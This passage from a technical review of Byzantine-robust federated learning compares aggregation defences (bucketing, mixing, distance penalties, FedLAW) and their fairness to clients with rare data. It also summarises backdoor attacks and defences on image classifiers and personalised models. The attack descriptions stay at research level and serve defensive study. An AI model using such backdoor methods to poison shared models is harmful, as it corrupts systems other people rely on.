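Besides overlapping in the features they use, the clients that remain after selection have to be diverse among themselves. If all eight majority clients had the head (0.8, 0.6), they would use both features but reveal only one direction, a fixed mixture of the two. Toso and colleagues require diversity among the honest clients and a κ below a threshold that falls as this diversity falls. Under such conditions, honest encoder updates can become more alike as training proceeds. Toso and colleagues leave open whether the limit on κ is fundamental or whether more data could replace it. In the two-feature example, unlimited data does not help, which suggests that some limit is unavoidable when only f honest clients carry a feature.

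*Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (Mishchenko, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under further assumptions, private parameters can remove the conflict if one set of shared parameters suits every client. The true encoder in the example suits all ten clients, but the four robust rules stall before they reach it.

Sometimes an organiser can decide how to distribute the data. Singh and Vaswani (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing*, prove that a geometric median can recover a shared linear representation when up to 40% of the participants are Byzantine. In their setting, each participant holds some of the examples for every task. In the example above, each participant would then have data from all ten clients, so every honest message would contain a correction for feature 2 in roughly the same proportion. Singh and Vaswani say that splitting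 the tasks among participants, as FedRep does, would need extra assumptions that limit heterogeneity. Hospitals and phone owners usually cannot redistribute their data this way.

The remaining option is to give the server information that does not come from the clients. Karimireddy and colleagues note that a server can overcome heterogeneity if it holds the entire training dataset, which is possible when it rents computers in a public cloud or recruits volunteers to share the work. FLTrust needs only a small trusted dataset. If the server had trusted examples whose labels depend on feature 2, it could apply the minority's correction, refit a head and measure the drop in error.

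However, the trusted examples have to include the rare feature. If they all resembled the majority's data, the head that fits them would give column 2 no weight, so the server could not measure any effect from the minority's correction. Comparing update directions would not help either, because the server's own update would change only column 1 and the minority's would change only column 2. The two updates would be orthogonal, so an honest client with rare data would look no more helpful than one that sent random numbers.

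## Defences that keep every client's contribution

A server without trusted data can avoid completely discarding any client's contribution. It can mix clients' updates before applying a robust rule, or add rejected updates back afterwards at a reduced weight. But any influence this restores to honest clients with unusual data is also available to Byzantine clients that send similar updates.

### Bucketing

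The bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues adds one step before the robust rule. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, splits them into buckets of s updates, and averages each bucket. It then applies the robust rule to the bucket averages instead of the individual updates. Because of the shuffle, the update from a client with rare data is averaged with different clients' updates in every round.

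Averaging makes the rule's inputs more alike. If the expected squared distance between two honest updates is at most ρ², then between the averages of two honest buckets it is at most ρ²/s. However, a single Byzantine client spoils its whole bucket. A median over 20 separate updates can withstand nine Byzantine clients, but a median over ten pairs can withstand only four, since five could spoil half the pairs. In general, bucketing reduces the share of Byzantine clients that a rule can tolerate by a factor of s.

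Karimireddy and colleagues proved that when s is as large as the rule's tolerance allows, the expected squared error of Krum or the geometric median is at most proportional to δρ², where δ is the Byzantine share. The expected error therefore vanishes as δ falls to zero, which these rules cannot guarantee on their own. However, the bound applies only to the average over random groupings, and an unlucky grouping can produce a much larger error.

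Karimireddy and colleagues repeated their two experiments on handwritten digits with buckets of two. These are the accuracies when each client held only one or a few digits:

| Rule | No attacker, rule alone | No attacker, with bucketing | Mimic attack, rule alone | Mimic attack, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
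| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

The medians improved most in the test without an attacker. About half the clients in that test held only the most common digit, so a random pair had about a one in four chance of containing two such clients. Most buckets therefore included a gradient for some other digit. The rarest digits probably gained less, because only one or two clients held each of them, so at most two buckets could contain them. The five most common digits made up about 97% of the test images, so even a score of 97.34% does not show that the model learned the other five.

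In the two-feature example, eight of ten clients teach the encoder feature 1 and two teach it feature 2. Pairing the clients at random gives five buckets. With probability 8/9, the two minority clients land in different pairs, and two buckets each carry half of the minority's correction. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest bucket values removes one of these halves and averages the other with two zeros, giving the correction a weight of ½ · ⅓ = 1/6. If the two minority clients share a pair, trimming removes the correction entirely. The expected weight is 8/9 · 1/6 = 4/27, or about 0.148, compared with 0.2 under plain averaging.

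But dropping one bucket at each end guarantees protection against only one Byzantine client, and the original example required protection against two. Two attackers will usually corrupt two pairs, so the server would have to drop two buckets at each end to be safe. The one remaining value would then contain no correction for feature 2. Most of the gain comes from tolerating one Byzantine client instead of two, since a trimmed mean set for one already gives the minority a weight of 0.125 without any bucketing.

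### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues replaced the random groups with groups chosen by distance. For each update, their method averages the n − f closest updates, including the update itself. The server then applies a robust rule to the n averages.

Each group leaves out only f updates, so any two groups share at least n − 2f members and their averages lie close together. A Byzantine update can enter an honest client's group only by being at least as close as an honest update that it displaces, which limits the damage it can do there. From these two facts Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing turns an (f, κ)-robust rule into an (f, κ′)-robust one with

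κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1)

Unlike the bucketing guarantee, this one holds for every set of inputs and does not depend on a favourable shuffle. Mixing helps most when there are few Byzantine clients. With 100 clients and one attacker, Krum's coefficient is at least 0.98 without mixing and at most about 0.57 with it. In the same case, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most about 0.06 without mixing, and the formula gives a slightly worse bound of about 0.09 with it. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why mixing also improves the trimmed mean in experiments.

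Mixing helps in the earlier example with six clients at +1 and five at −1, where Krum and both medians returned +1. With f = 1, each client at +1 averages six values of +1 with four of −1 and gets 0.2, while each client at −1 gets 0. All three rules now return 0.2, which is much closer to the average of 1/11.

However, mixing does not help a lone outlier. Take the seven updates 0, 2, 5, 8, 9, 12 and 48, again with f = 1. Mixing leaves 48 out of the average for each of the six smaller updates, which all become 6, and leaves 0 out of the average for 48, which becomes 14. All four robust rules then return 6. This is exactly right if 48 is the Byzantine update. If 48 is honest and 0 is Byzantine, the squared error is 64, whereas without mixing it is 46.24 for the trimmed mean and 36 for the medians.

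The same thing happens in the two-feature example with f = 2. Each majority client averages the eight identical majority messages, so its message does not change. Each minority client averages two minority messages with six majority ones. The trimmed mean drops both mixed messages, so feature 2 gets no correction. If the server sets f = 1, each majority client must include one minority message among the nine it averages, and the correction reaches the final update even when the final rule is a median. The table shows the weight that each combination gives to the minority's correction.

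| Rule | Set for one Byzantine client | Set for two |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean after bucketing in pairs | 0.148 (expected) | 0 |
| Trimmed mean after mixing | 0.125 | 0 |
| Either median | 0 | 0 |
| Either median after bucketing in pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Either median after mixing | 0.111 | 0 |

Mixing requires the server to compute the distance between every pair of updates, so with n clients the work grows with n² times the number of parameters. Krum already needs this much computation, but the computation for the coordinate-wise median alone grows only linearly with n.

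Allouah and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven mixtures of digits. They ran five attacks and reported each method's best accuracy during training. The table gives each method's result under the attack that reduced its accuracy the most. With no attacker, plain averaging reached 98.03%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
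| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

With bucketing, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean get the same score because they compute the same result. Seventeen clients form nine buckets, and four attackers can spoil four of them. The trimmed mean must therefore drop the four highest and four lowest bucket values in each coordinate, which leaves only the median.

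Mixing gave the best worst-case result for every rule, but it did not give the best result in every comparison. Under an attack that hides small shifts within the normal spread of honest updates, the geometric median reached 92.01% alone and 81.26% with mixing. The remaining gap to 98.03% is also large. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, from the same research group, adds that methods with optimal guarantees have often relied on clipping updates beforehand to succeed in experiments.

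### Distance penalties

A server can also let the robust rule make its choice and then return what the rule rejected. Errami and Bergou, in *Tolerating Outliers* (2024), proposed this with hospitals in mind, where a robust rule might filter out updates from records of rare diseases or unusual responses to treatment. The method has three steps:

1. Apply a robust rule to get an output g and a set of kept updates. For a rule that blends updates, such as a median, the output itself is the only kept item.
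2. Give each kept item the weight α. Give each rejected update xᵢ the weight β · min(1, 1/‖xᵢ − g‖).
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and take the weighted average.

Once an update is more than a distance of 1 from g, doubling its distance halves its weight. Its pull on the result, before rescaling, is the weight times the distance, so beyond that point the pull stays at β however far away the update is. Centred clipping limits updates in the same way, and the penalty method in effect clips updates to a radius of 1 around the robust output.

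The extra cost is small, since the server needs only one distance per client. But the guarantee gets weaker. Errami and Bergou bound the squared error by 2κG², where G² is the limit on heterogeneity, plus

2 · (βr / αp)² · (1 + √(κG²))²

where p is the number of kept items and r the number of returned updates. This second term grows with the square of the returned weight. It also remains when all honest clients agree, so the method is no longer (f, κ)-robust.

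This defence can therefore preserve feature 2, which every (f, κ)-robust rule with f = 2 must lose. In the two-feature example, a minority message is 0.68 away from Krum's output. Because this distance is less than 1, with α = β every message keeps its full weight and the server computes the plain average, in which the minority's correction has a weight of 0.2.

Attackers also gain some influence, but it is limited. Suppose two attackers replace the minority clients and send very long messages that push column 1 of the encoder away from feature 1. This would ruin the encoder under plain averaging. With this defence, each attacker can pull only as hard as a message of length 1, and the eight honest clients would settle at an error of about 0.07, far below the 0.64 that the minority clients suffer from losing feature 2.

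The proved bound does not capture this favourable result. Krum keeps one message and returns nine, so with α = β the extra term is at least 2 · 9² = 162, while the squared length of an honest message is 0.23. The term falls below 0.01 only if β is less than about 0.8% of α, and the minority's correction would then have a weight of only about 0.015. Errami and Bergou found that α = β worked best overall in their experiments, although their theory guarantees very little for that setting.

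The favourable result also depends on the scale of the updates, because the threshold is fixed at 1. If every honest message were a hundred times shorter, an attacker could send one a hundred times longer than the rest without penalty. A fixed clipping radius has the same weakness.

Errami and Bergou compared all three repairs on MNIST with 20% Byzantine clients and very uneven data. The table shows the lowest accuracy across six attacks.

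| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 85.9% | 86.1% | 51.5% | 86.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.8% | 14.0% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2% | 20.0% | 52.2% | 85.0% |
| Geometric median | 62.0% | 87.0% | 64.6% | 74.6% |

(The paper's own summary column gives 78.1% for the geometric median with penalties, but its score under one attack was 74.6%.)

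Penalties restored the performance of the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, and the two had nearly identical scores under all six attacks. The scores were probably so similar because the formula counts either rule's robust output as one item among all the returned updates. If those updates lie close together, the result is nearly the plain average, whichever rule the server started with.

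Whether bucketing or mixing performs better depends on the experiment. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, mixing had the better worst case for all four rules, but here bucketing was far better for Multi-Krum and the geometric median. The two groups used different attacks, and new attacks could change the ranking again. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* found that two older attacks become much stronger once the attacker adjusts them to the spread of honest updates, and it calls for re-evaluating published robustness claims.

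Errami and Bergou aimed to include outliers but measured only overall accuracy. Their results show that returning rejected updates need not damage the model, but not how much the clients with unusual data gained.

### The cost of misjudging the number of attackers

Mixing and trimming both require the server to choose f, and the examples so far have assumed that it chooses well. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) studied the effects of a poor choice in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. They write f̂ for the number of Byzantine clients the server assumes and f for the true number.

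If f̂ is at least f, the coefficient κ of any rule built to tolerate f̂ Byzantine clients is at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

The earlier lower bound is the special case f̂ = f, and the same argument proves both bounds. A rule that must be safe against f̂ Byzantine clients has to ignore f̂ clients that disagree when all the others agree, even if those f̂ clients are all honest.

With 20 clients and no attackers, assuming two attackers gives a factor of 2/18, or 0.11, and assuming six gives 6/14, or 0.43. In training, the squared gradient that remains in the worst case is at least this factor times G², so assuming more attackers raises this lower bound more when clients differ more. Krum after mixing matches the bound up to a constant, which is 84 in the proof. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had already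 proved that the worst-case error with no attackers grows with the number of attackers a rule can tolerate.

In the two-feature example with ten honest clients and f̂ = 2, the factor is 2/8, which equals the ratio of squared error to heterogeneity for a rule that returns the majority message.

If a defence underestimates the number of attackers, the damage they can do has no limit. If four attackers all push the same way, a trimmed mean that drops three values at each end leaves at least one extreme value in the average, and that value can be as large as the attacker likes. Chen and colleagues proved that training can then diverge, whatever the starting point or step size.

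The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median don't require the server to choose f̂. But the coordinate-wise median behaves as if f̂ were always set to its maximum. With 20 clients and no attackers, its coefficient is 9/11, or 0.82, the same value the formula gives for f̂ = 9, the largest number of attackers any rule could tolerate.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using a standard image classifier. The Byzantine clients sent random noise. The table shows accuracy for selected values of f̂, both when clients had very different mixtures of classes and when they had similar ones.

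| Assumed number f̂ | No attackers, different data | No attackers, similar data | Four attackers, different data | Four attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 80.24% | 10.01% | 10.01% |
| 3 | 51.87% | 78.28% | 11.46% | 25.70% |
| 4 | 48.47% | 77.93% | 54.58% | 75.80% |
| 5 | 47.25% | 77.67% | 49.83% | 75.77% |
| 7 | 43.38% | 77.87% | 43.69% | 74.02% |

When clients' data differed and there were four attackers, underestimating the number of attackers by one reduced performance by 43 percentage points, while overestimating it by one reduced performance by about five. An operator who is unsure of the number therefore has good reason to overestimate it. Overestimating does little harm when clients' data is similar, but when the data differs and nobody attacks, preparing for seven attackers reduces performance by 22 points.

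With f̂ = 4 and different data, accuracy was 54.58% with four attackers and 48.47% with none. The likely reason is that the trimmed mean drops eight of the 16 values for each parameter in either case. When attackers are present, some of the dropped values are noise, so fewer honest clients' values are lost.

### Reweighting after filtering

Even if the server removes exactly the right clients, the remaining clients' data may be unbalanced. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* that giving all remaining clients equal weight can then neglect some labels. Their method, FedLAW, learns the clients' weights together with the model.

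Each training step takes two rounds of communication. The clients first send their gradients, and the server uses the current client weights to build a trial model. The clients then return their losses and gradients on this trial model. The server raises the weight of a client whose original gradient points the same way as the weighted average of the new gradients, and lowers the weight of a client that reports a high loss. It keeps the highest-scoring clients, sets the other weights to zero, and caps each client's weight. The number of clients to keep depends on the share that are Byzantine, so the server has to estimate that share in this method too.

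In the experiments, this limit left little room for reweighting. With 200 clients, 40% of them Byzantine, FedLAW kept at most 120 and gave each a weight of at most 1/110. Equal weights would be 1/120, so no client's weight could exceed an equal share by more than about 9%. Most of FedLAW's advantage over other rules in this setting must therefore come from which clients it keeps.

Parsa and colleagues divided the clients into ten groups and gave each group about 90% of the images of one class. The attackers made up whole groups, so when 40% of clients were attackers, they held about 93% of the images of four classes. The table shows accuracy in this setting. Bulyan is a robust rule that selects updates with Krum and then combines them parameter by parameter.

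| Dataset and attack | FedLAW | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wrong labels | 87.45% | 87.53% | 71.21% | 56.11% |
| MNIST, reversed gradients | 87.41% | 83.80% | 52.38% | 10.00% |
| MNIST, small hidden shifts | 70.10% | 21.23% | 56.70% | 84.22% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 58.86% | 53.57% | 43.45% | 41.24% |
| CIFAR-10, reversed gradients | 59.38% | 56.24% | 38.17% | 10.00% |

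FedLAW led or nearly led in four of these five tests. In the fifth, where the attack hides small shifts within the normal spread of updates, it scored 14 points below plain averaging, so filtering apparently did more harm than the attack. Centred clipping with bucketing, which drops no clients, reached 82.69% in the same test.

FedLAW also removed some honest clients. In its hardest test on CIFAR-10, which combined two kinds of attack, it caught about 90% of the attackers but excluded roughly 13 of the 120 honest clients, who made up about 15% of all exclusions. The weights usually settled within 20 rounds, so an excluded client has little chance to return.

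In the two-feature example, the honest clients most at risk are those in the minority. If FedLAW starts with equal weights and keeps eight of the ten clients, the two minority clients score lower on both criteria and are dropped in the first round. Their gradients are orthogonal to the majority's, so they match only a fifth of the average, and their loss on the trial model is higher because the majority's feature improves faster. After that round, the average contains only majority gradients, which don't overlap with the minority's, and the minority's loss stays high because no other client trains its feature.

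## Image classifiers: rare honest data and private heads under backdoor attack

The minority clients that FedLAW would drop come from an invented example, but *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan et al., 2020) reports a similar test with real photographs. A few honest clients received images unlike any the other clients held, and the test recorded whether backdoor defences accepted their updates. Later experiments examined whether private heads can keep a backdoor out. If they can, the server has less reason to reject any client.

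### Photographs of two airlines

Wang and colleagues studied backdoors that rely on rare but natural inputs. CIFAR-10 contains thousands of planes but none from Southwest Airlines. If an attacker trains the model to classify Southwest planes as trucks, the mistake will not show up on the standard test images.

In their first fairness test, 200 clients held uneven mixtures of the CIFAR-10 classes, and ten took part in each round. The researchers divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker, who labelled them "truck", and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. They then counted how often the server accepted each client's update.

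Krum never selected any of these eleven clients. It keeps only one update per round, so it rejects ordinary clients most of the time too, but random selection would have picked one of the ten honest clients about once in 20 rounds. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from these ten, but only in rounds where at least two of them took part. In about 65% of the rounds that any one of them joins, none of the other nine is present, and Multi-Krum always rejected its update in those rounds.

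This happens because the two rules give a client with unusual data a good score only if similar clients are present. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a similar finding by Touat and colleagues for clients from minority groups. Small federations are especially vulnerable. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), a study of collaborating hospitals, points out that distance-based selection needs a minimum number of honest neighbours, and a hospital with unusual patients may have none.

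A second test measured the harm from this exclusion. The 90 clients held similar mixtures of CIFAR-10 images, and all of them took part in every round. One honest client also held 588 correctly labeled photographs of planes from another carrier, WOW Airlines. The attacker spent 50 rounds trying to plant the Southwest backdoor. Wang and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the model's accuracy on the worst-served client's data by its accuracy on the best-served client's, so 1 means equal treatment.

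Krum stopped the backdoor but also rejected the client with the photographs of WOW planes, so the model classified those planes poorly and the fairness ratio was low. With no defence, the ratio was higher, but the model also learned the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues plotted these results without stating exact values, but the set-up indicates how large the loss could be. An equal share of CIFAR-10 is about 556 images, so the WOW photographs made up slightly more than half of that client's data. If the model got all of them wrong, it would be about half as accurate for this client as for the others. Average accuracy would hardly change, because the WOW photographs were only about 1% of the training images.

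Defences that reject no updates can also be unfair. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the combined model, which weakened the backdoor but reduced overall accuracy. As they added more noise, accuracy fell further on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary planes.

### Why distance does not separate the two

In the airline tests, the honest clients and the attacker were outliers for the same reason: they held photographs that nobody else had.

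Suppose the current model is undecided only between "plane" and "truck" for one photograph of a Southwest plane. With the usual training loss, the correction a client sends for the model's output grows with the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives to the client's label. The table shows this gap for an honest client and for an attacker who labels the photograph "truck".

| Model's probability for "plane" | Gap for the honest client | Gap for the attacker |
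|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the first row, only the attacker stands out, but the model already recognises the plane and has little to learn from the honest client. The model most needs the honest client's correction in the last row, where that client is a larger outlier than the attacker.

Accidental errors can also look like rare data. *FedPCA* (2025) reports that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher losses than ordinary clients, so giving high-loss clients more weight amplifies wrong labels, while giving them less weight neglects rare data. *FUSE* (2026) addresses a form of training that enlarges the updates of high-loss clients to make the model fairer, which means a large update may be legitimate or malicious. Its defence uses a small trusted dataset to tell them apart, and it rejected between 0% and 9.7%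 of honest high-loss updates across four benchmarks. As in the two-feature example, its accuracy probably depends on how well the trusted data covers the rare cases.

An attacker can also deliberately keep its update close to the others, which an honest client has no reason to do. Wang and colleagues found that Krum and Multi-Krum stopped an attacker on CIFAR-10 that only changed its training data, but attackers that also limited the size of their updates got past every defence tested. Krum strengthened the attack, because when it picked the attacker's update, no honest update diluted it. A server that uses Krum could therefore reject updates from the honest owners of Southwest photographs and still accept the attacker's.

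Wang and colleagues also proved that a backdoor need not require a large change to the model. Their theorem starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to make a network misclassify them. If alterations of size at most ε can fool the network on m rare inputs, then changing the weights W of a single layer can plant the same mistakes permanently, with

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε√m / ρ

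where W′ is the changed layer and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's inputs over all the examples. The theorem assumes that these layer inputs are linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are examples. Few practical networks meet this condition on a full dataset. The theorem also establishes only that such weights exist, and training might not reach them.

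Inspecting the finished model for backdoors is also difficult. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network deviates from the correct labelling anywhere is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm solves every case. They also constructed networks whose backdoors occupy such a tiny part of the input space that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss them.

Honest clients with rare data help defend against backdoors. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients a share of the rare examples with correct labels, the backdoor weakened in all five of their tasks, which covered images, handwriting and text. The backdoor was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of these examples, but weaker when they held 90%. A rule that rejects such clients therefore removes updates that would have counteracted the backdoor.

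### Private layers against simple backdoors

With private heads, an attacker can no longer send other clients a complete classifier. In *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is enough to stop backdoors. They compared six personalisation methods under four common attacks, using CIFAR-10 divided among 100 clients and a collection of handwritten characters from 200 writers. One attacker took part in every tenth round. It could change its own training images and labels but otherwise had to train normally.

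Four of the methods share the whole model. They include Ditto, which keeps each client's private model close to the shared one, and plain fine-tuning, in which each client continues to train the finished shared model on its own data. The other two share only part of the model. FedRep keeps the head private, and FedBN keeps the batch normalisation layers private. These layers rescale the network's intermediate values.

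The strongest attack on CIFAR-10, Blended, succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images under ordinary federated averaging, without lowering accuracy on clean images. FedRep kept Blended's success rate below 20% and the other three attacks' rates below 10%. FedBN kept all four below 20% on ResNet-18, the larger of the two networks tested. The methods that share the whole model did not protect reliably against the attacks. One of them, pFedMe, seemed to resist when clients trained for three passes per round, but the attack success rate rose by 15% when they trained for six.

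Qin and colleagues also tested standard defences on a single shared model. Krum made the Blended attack less successful but greatly reduced accuracy. Multi-Krum, which averaged seven of the ten updates, preserved more accuracy but did not stop the attack. Clipping and added noise helped only at settings that also damaged accuracy. In these tests FedRep protected better without such a loss of accuracy, and the server did not have to reject any clients.

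To find out where FedRep stopped the backdoor, the researchers plotted the shared encoder's features for images from four honest clients and the attacker. Most triggered images formed their own cluster, so the encoder had learned to recognise the trigger, but the honest clients' heads had never learned to connect it with the attacker's chosen label.

FedBN's protection depended on heterogeneity between clients. When every client had a similar mixture of classes, the private layers also became more similar, and attacks succeeded more often. On ResNet-18, FedBN gave no protection in this setting. Differences between clients make it harder for a server to recognise harmful updates, but here they kept the backdoor from spreading.

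### Retraining the head on clean data

The same idea can repair a model after training. In Qin and colleagues' Simple-Tuning method, each client replaces the finished model's head with a randomly initialized one, then trains it on its own data for ten passes with the encoder fixed. The table shows the attack success rate for models trained by federated averaging on CIFAR-10. BadNet is another of the four attacks, and the smaller network has two convolutional layers.

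| Network and attack | Original model | Existing head trained further | New head trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNet | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, Blended | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Smaller network, BadNet | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Smaller network, Blended | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

Training the existing head further had almost no effect, although the clients used clean data in both cases. In a separate test on the smaller network, even fine-tuning the whole model for 50 passes left the success rate unchanged.

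The arithmetic of a linear head suggests why. The head scores class c by adding up the encoder's features φⱼ(x), each multiplied by a weight w_cj. When a client trains on one image, the weight changes in proportion to

(y_c − p_c) · φⱼ(x)

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and y_c is 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one feature responds only to the trigger. On clean images this feature is zero, so training on clean data never changes its weights. A head inherited from a poisoned model therefore keeps its strong link between the trigger and the attacker's label. A new head starts with a small random weight there, which stays small.

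This explanation assumes that the trigger has its own feature. If the encoder instead gives triggered images the features it uses for the attacker's chosen class, every client that needs to recognise that class must give those features large weights, so a new head trained on clean data will also respond to the trigger. The 39% to 47% success that remained on ResNet-18 may mean that part of the association was already in the encoder.

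### Adaptive attacks

Within months, *You can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) disputed the protection that Qin and colleagues had found. The largest test since then is by Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*. They compared a new attack designed for personalised federated learning with five earlier ones, across ten personalisation methods and four datasets. Each experiment had 100 clients, ten of them malicious.

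The new attack succeeded on more than 80% of triggered inputs for every method and dataset when the server used no defence. Against FedRep, its success rate ranged from 93.3% on small clothing images to 100% on network traffic from household devices. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed.

Lyu and colleagues then combined the personalisation methods with robust aggregation. The table gives their results for FedRep on CIFAR-10. Of the rules in the table, DnC finds the main direction in which the updates differ and drops those that lie farthest along it. FLAME clusters the updates, drops the outliers, clips the rest and adds noise.

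| Server's rule | Accuracy, no attack | Highest success of five earlier attacks | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.2% | 73.7% | 99.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 91.8% | 44.8% | 99.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 92.2% | 41.0% | 97.9% |
| DnC | 92.1% | 49.7% | 99.3% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 38.4% | 97.9% |

In the first row, even an earlier attack succeeded on 73.7% of triggered images, which is already much worse than what Qin and colleagues found. One likely reason is that a tenth of the clients were malicious instead of one in a hundred, and some of the attacks also interfered with the training procedure. FedRep's original result therefore depended partly on a weak attacker.

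Adding a robust rule to private heads made the earlier attacks less successful but made almost no difference against the adaptive attack. Accuracy barely fell, except with FLAME. But the accuracy figures are averages over honest clients, and the WOW Airlines test shows that an average can reveal little about one client with rare data.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned model's similarity to a clean one. The two models' decision boundaries, which separate inputs assigned to different classes, stay close together, so there is little for a distance-based rule to detect or for training on clean data to undo. Lyu and colleagues also tried two defences that clients ran on their own devices, but neither helped reliably. On the clothing and network data, the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time against both.

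Their FedBN results are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, most match those of plain fine-tuning to the last decimal place, even though the two methods share different parts of the network.

Later work on other attacks supports this. *Bad-PFL* agrees that earlier backdoors tend to fade in personalised models, but presents one that persists. *DCInject* (2026) reports higher success rates against personalised models than previous attacks achieved, in tests that included photographs of traffic signs and house numbers. According to the paper, its backdoor changes the feature representations that all clients share, and personalisation does not remove it. Outside image classification, Mitra and colleagues similarly found that private heads gave no protection on turbofan data when the poison acted on the shared encoder.

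The opposite arrangement, with a fixed encoder and a shared head, slows a backdoor but doesn't stop it. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), clients trained a shared head on a fixed encoder, so the head could learn the backdoor only from traces of the trigger in the encoder's output. In the strongest setting, the attack succeeded on 54.71% of triggered images, compared with a background rate of 0.42%. In a weaker setting, the success rate had reached 31.27% by round 50 and was still rising.

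If the association can sit in the encoder, a client may need a private encoder as well. In *BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each client trains two complete models, one that it exchanges with the server and one that never leaves the device. Each model learns partly by imitating the other. The private model gives less weight to the shared model's deeper layers, where the researchers expect triggers to have the most effect. It also learns to base its predictions on similar regions of each image, which is meant to help filter out the trigger.

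On CIFAR-10, this defence reduced the success rate of Lyu and colleagues' attack from 100% to 6.23%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 86%. Clients can thus still learn from one another without copying the shared encoder directly, but each has to train a second model. Both adaptive attacks in this test were designed to defeat other personalisation methods, so the result does not establish how well the defence would withstand an attack designed to defeat it.

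## Aircraft-engine prediction with private heads and Krum

Private heads help honest clients whose data differ, and robust rules limit the harm that Byzantine clients can do. Mitra and colleagues tested the two together on models that predict when aircraft engines will fail. The combination stopped a backdoor but made the predictions less accurate, probably less accurate than if each client had trained alone. The researchers call this "an inherent tension between robust update selection and collaborative representation learning".

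### Four operators with different engine faults

The data come from C-MAPSS, a NASA simulation of turbofan engines that run until they fail. *FedCMAPSS* (Sorrenti, Pennisi and colleagues, 2026) describes its four subsets, which differ in the number of flight conditions (one or six) and fault types (one or two). Mitra and colleagues mainly used the two subsets with a single flight condition. In one, every engine's compressor wears out. In the other, the fan can fail as well. The researchers split each subset's 100 training engines between two clients, so clients 1 and 2 held engines with compressor faults only, and clients 3 and 4 held engines with both kinds of fault.

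The model reads 17 sensors over the last 30 cycles, where a cycle is roughly one flight. It predicts how many cycles the engine has left, capped at 125, and whether the engine will fail within 30 cycles. The network has only 30,018 parameters, with 29,888 in the encoder and 65 in each of the two heads. All four clients take part in each of the 50 rounds. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in cycles, which give large mistakes extra weight.

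### What private heads gained

Mitra and colleagues compared each method with two baselines. A model trained on all four clients' pooled data had an error of 13.77 cycles, and clients that trained alone averaged 17.92. The table shows how much of this 4.15-cycle gap each method closed when every client was honest.

| Method | Error | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| FedRep | 15.02 | 69.9% |
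| FedRep with clustering | 15.15 | 66.9% |
| Proximal regularisation | 17.07 | 21.0% |
| Server reweighting | 17.49 | 10.4% |
| Plain averaging | 17.95 | −0.7% |

Proximal regularisation penalises a client for moving far from the model it received. Server reweighting gives more weight to clients whose models detect faults well on validation data. The clustered version of FedRep averages encoders only among clients whose updates point in similar directions, but at the best round of each run it grouped all four clients together.

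Mitra and colleagues concluded that plain averaging gained nothing here because a single head cannot serve both families of faults. The finding that it gained nothing is based on one training run. In their attack experiments, they ran plain averaging on the same data with five random seeds, including the one that gave the 17.95, and the mean error with no attacker was 16.59. With that error, plain averaging would close about 32% of the gap, more than proximal regularisation or server reweighting did over three seeds. FedRep would still lead by about 1.6 cycles.

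FedRep's 70% is also too high, because each FedRep client was tested only on its own kind of engine, while each local-only model was tested on both kinds, including faults that some clients had never seen. For local-only clients on their own subsets, the paper gives approximate errors of 15.0 for compressor faults and 18.0 for both kinds of fault, an average of 16.5. Models trained on all the engines of one subset had errors of 14.76 and 12.69, an average of about 13.7. FedRep closes about 53% of the gap between these two averages.

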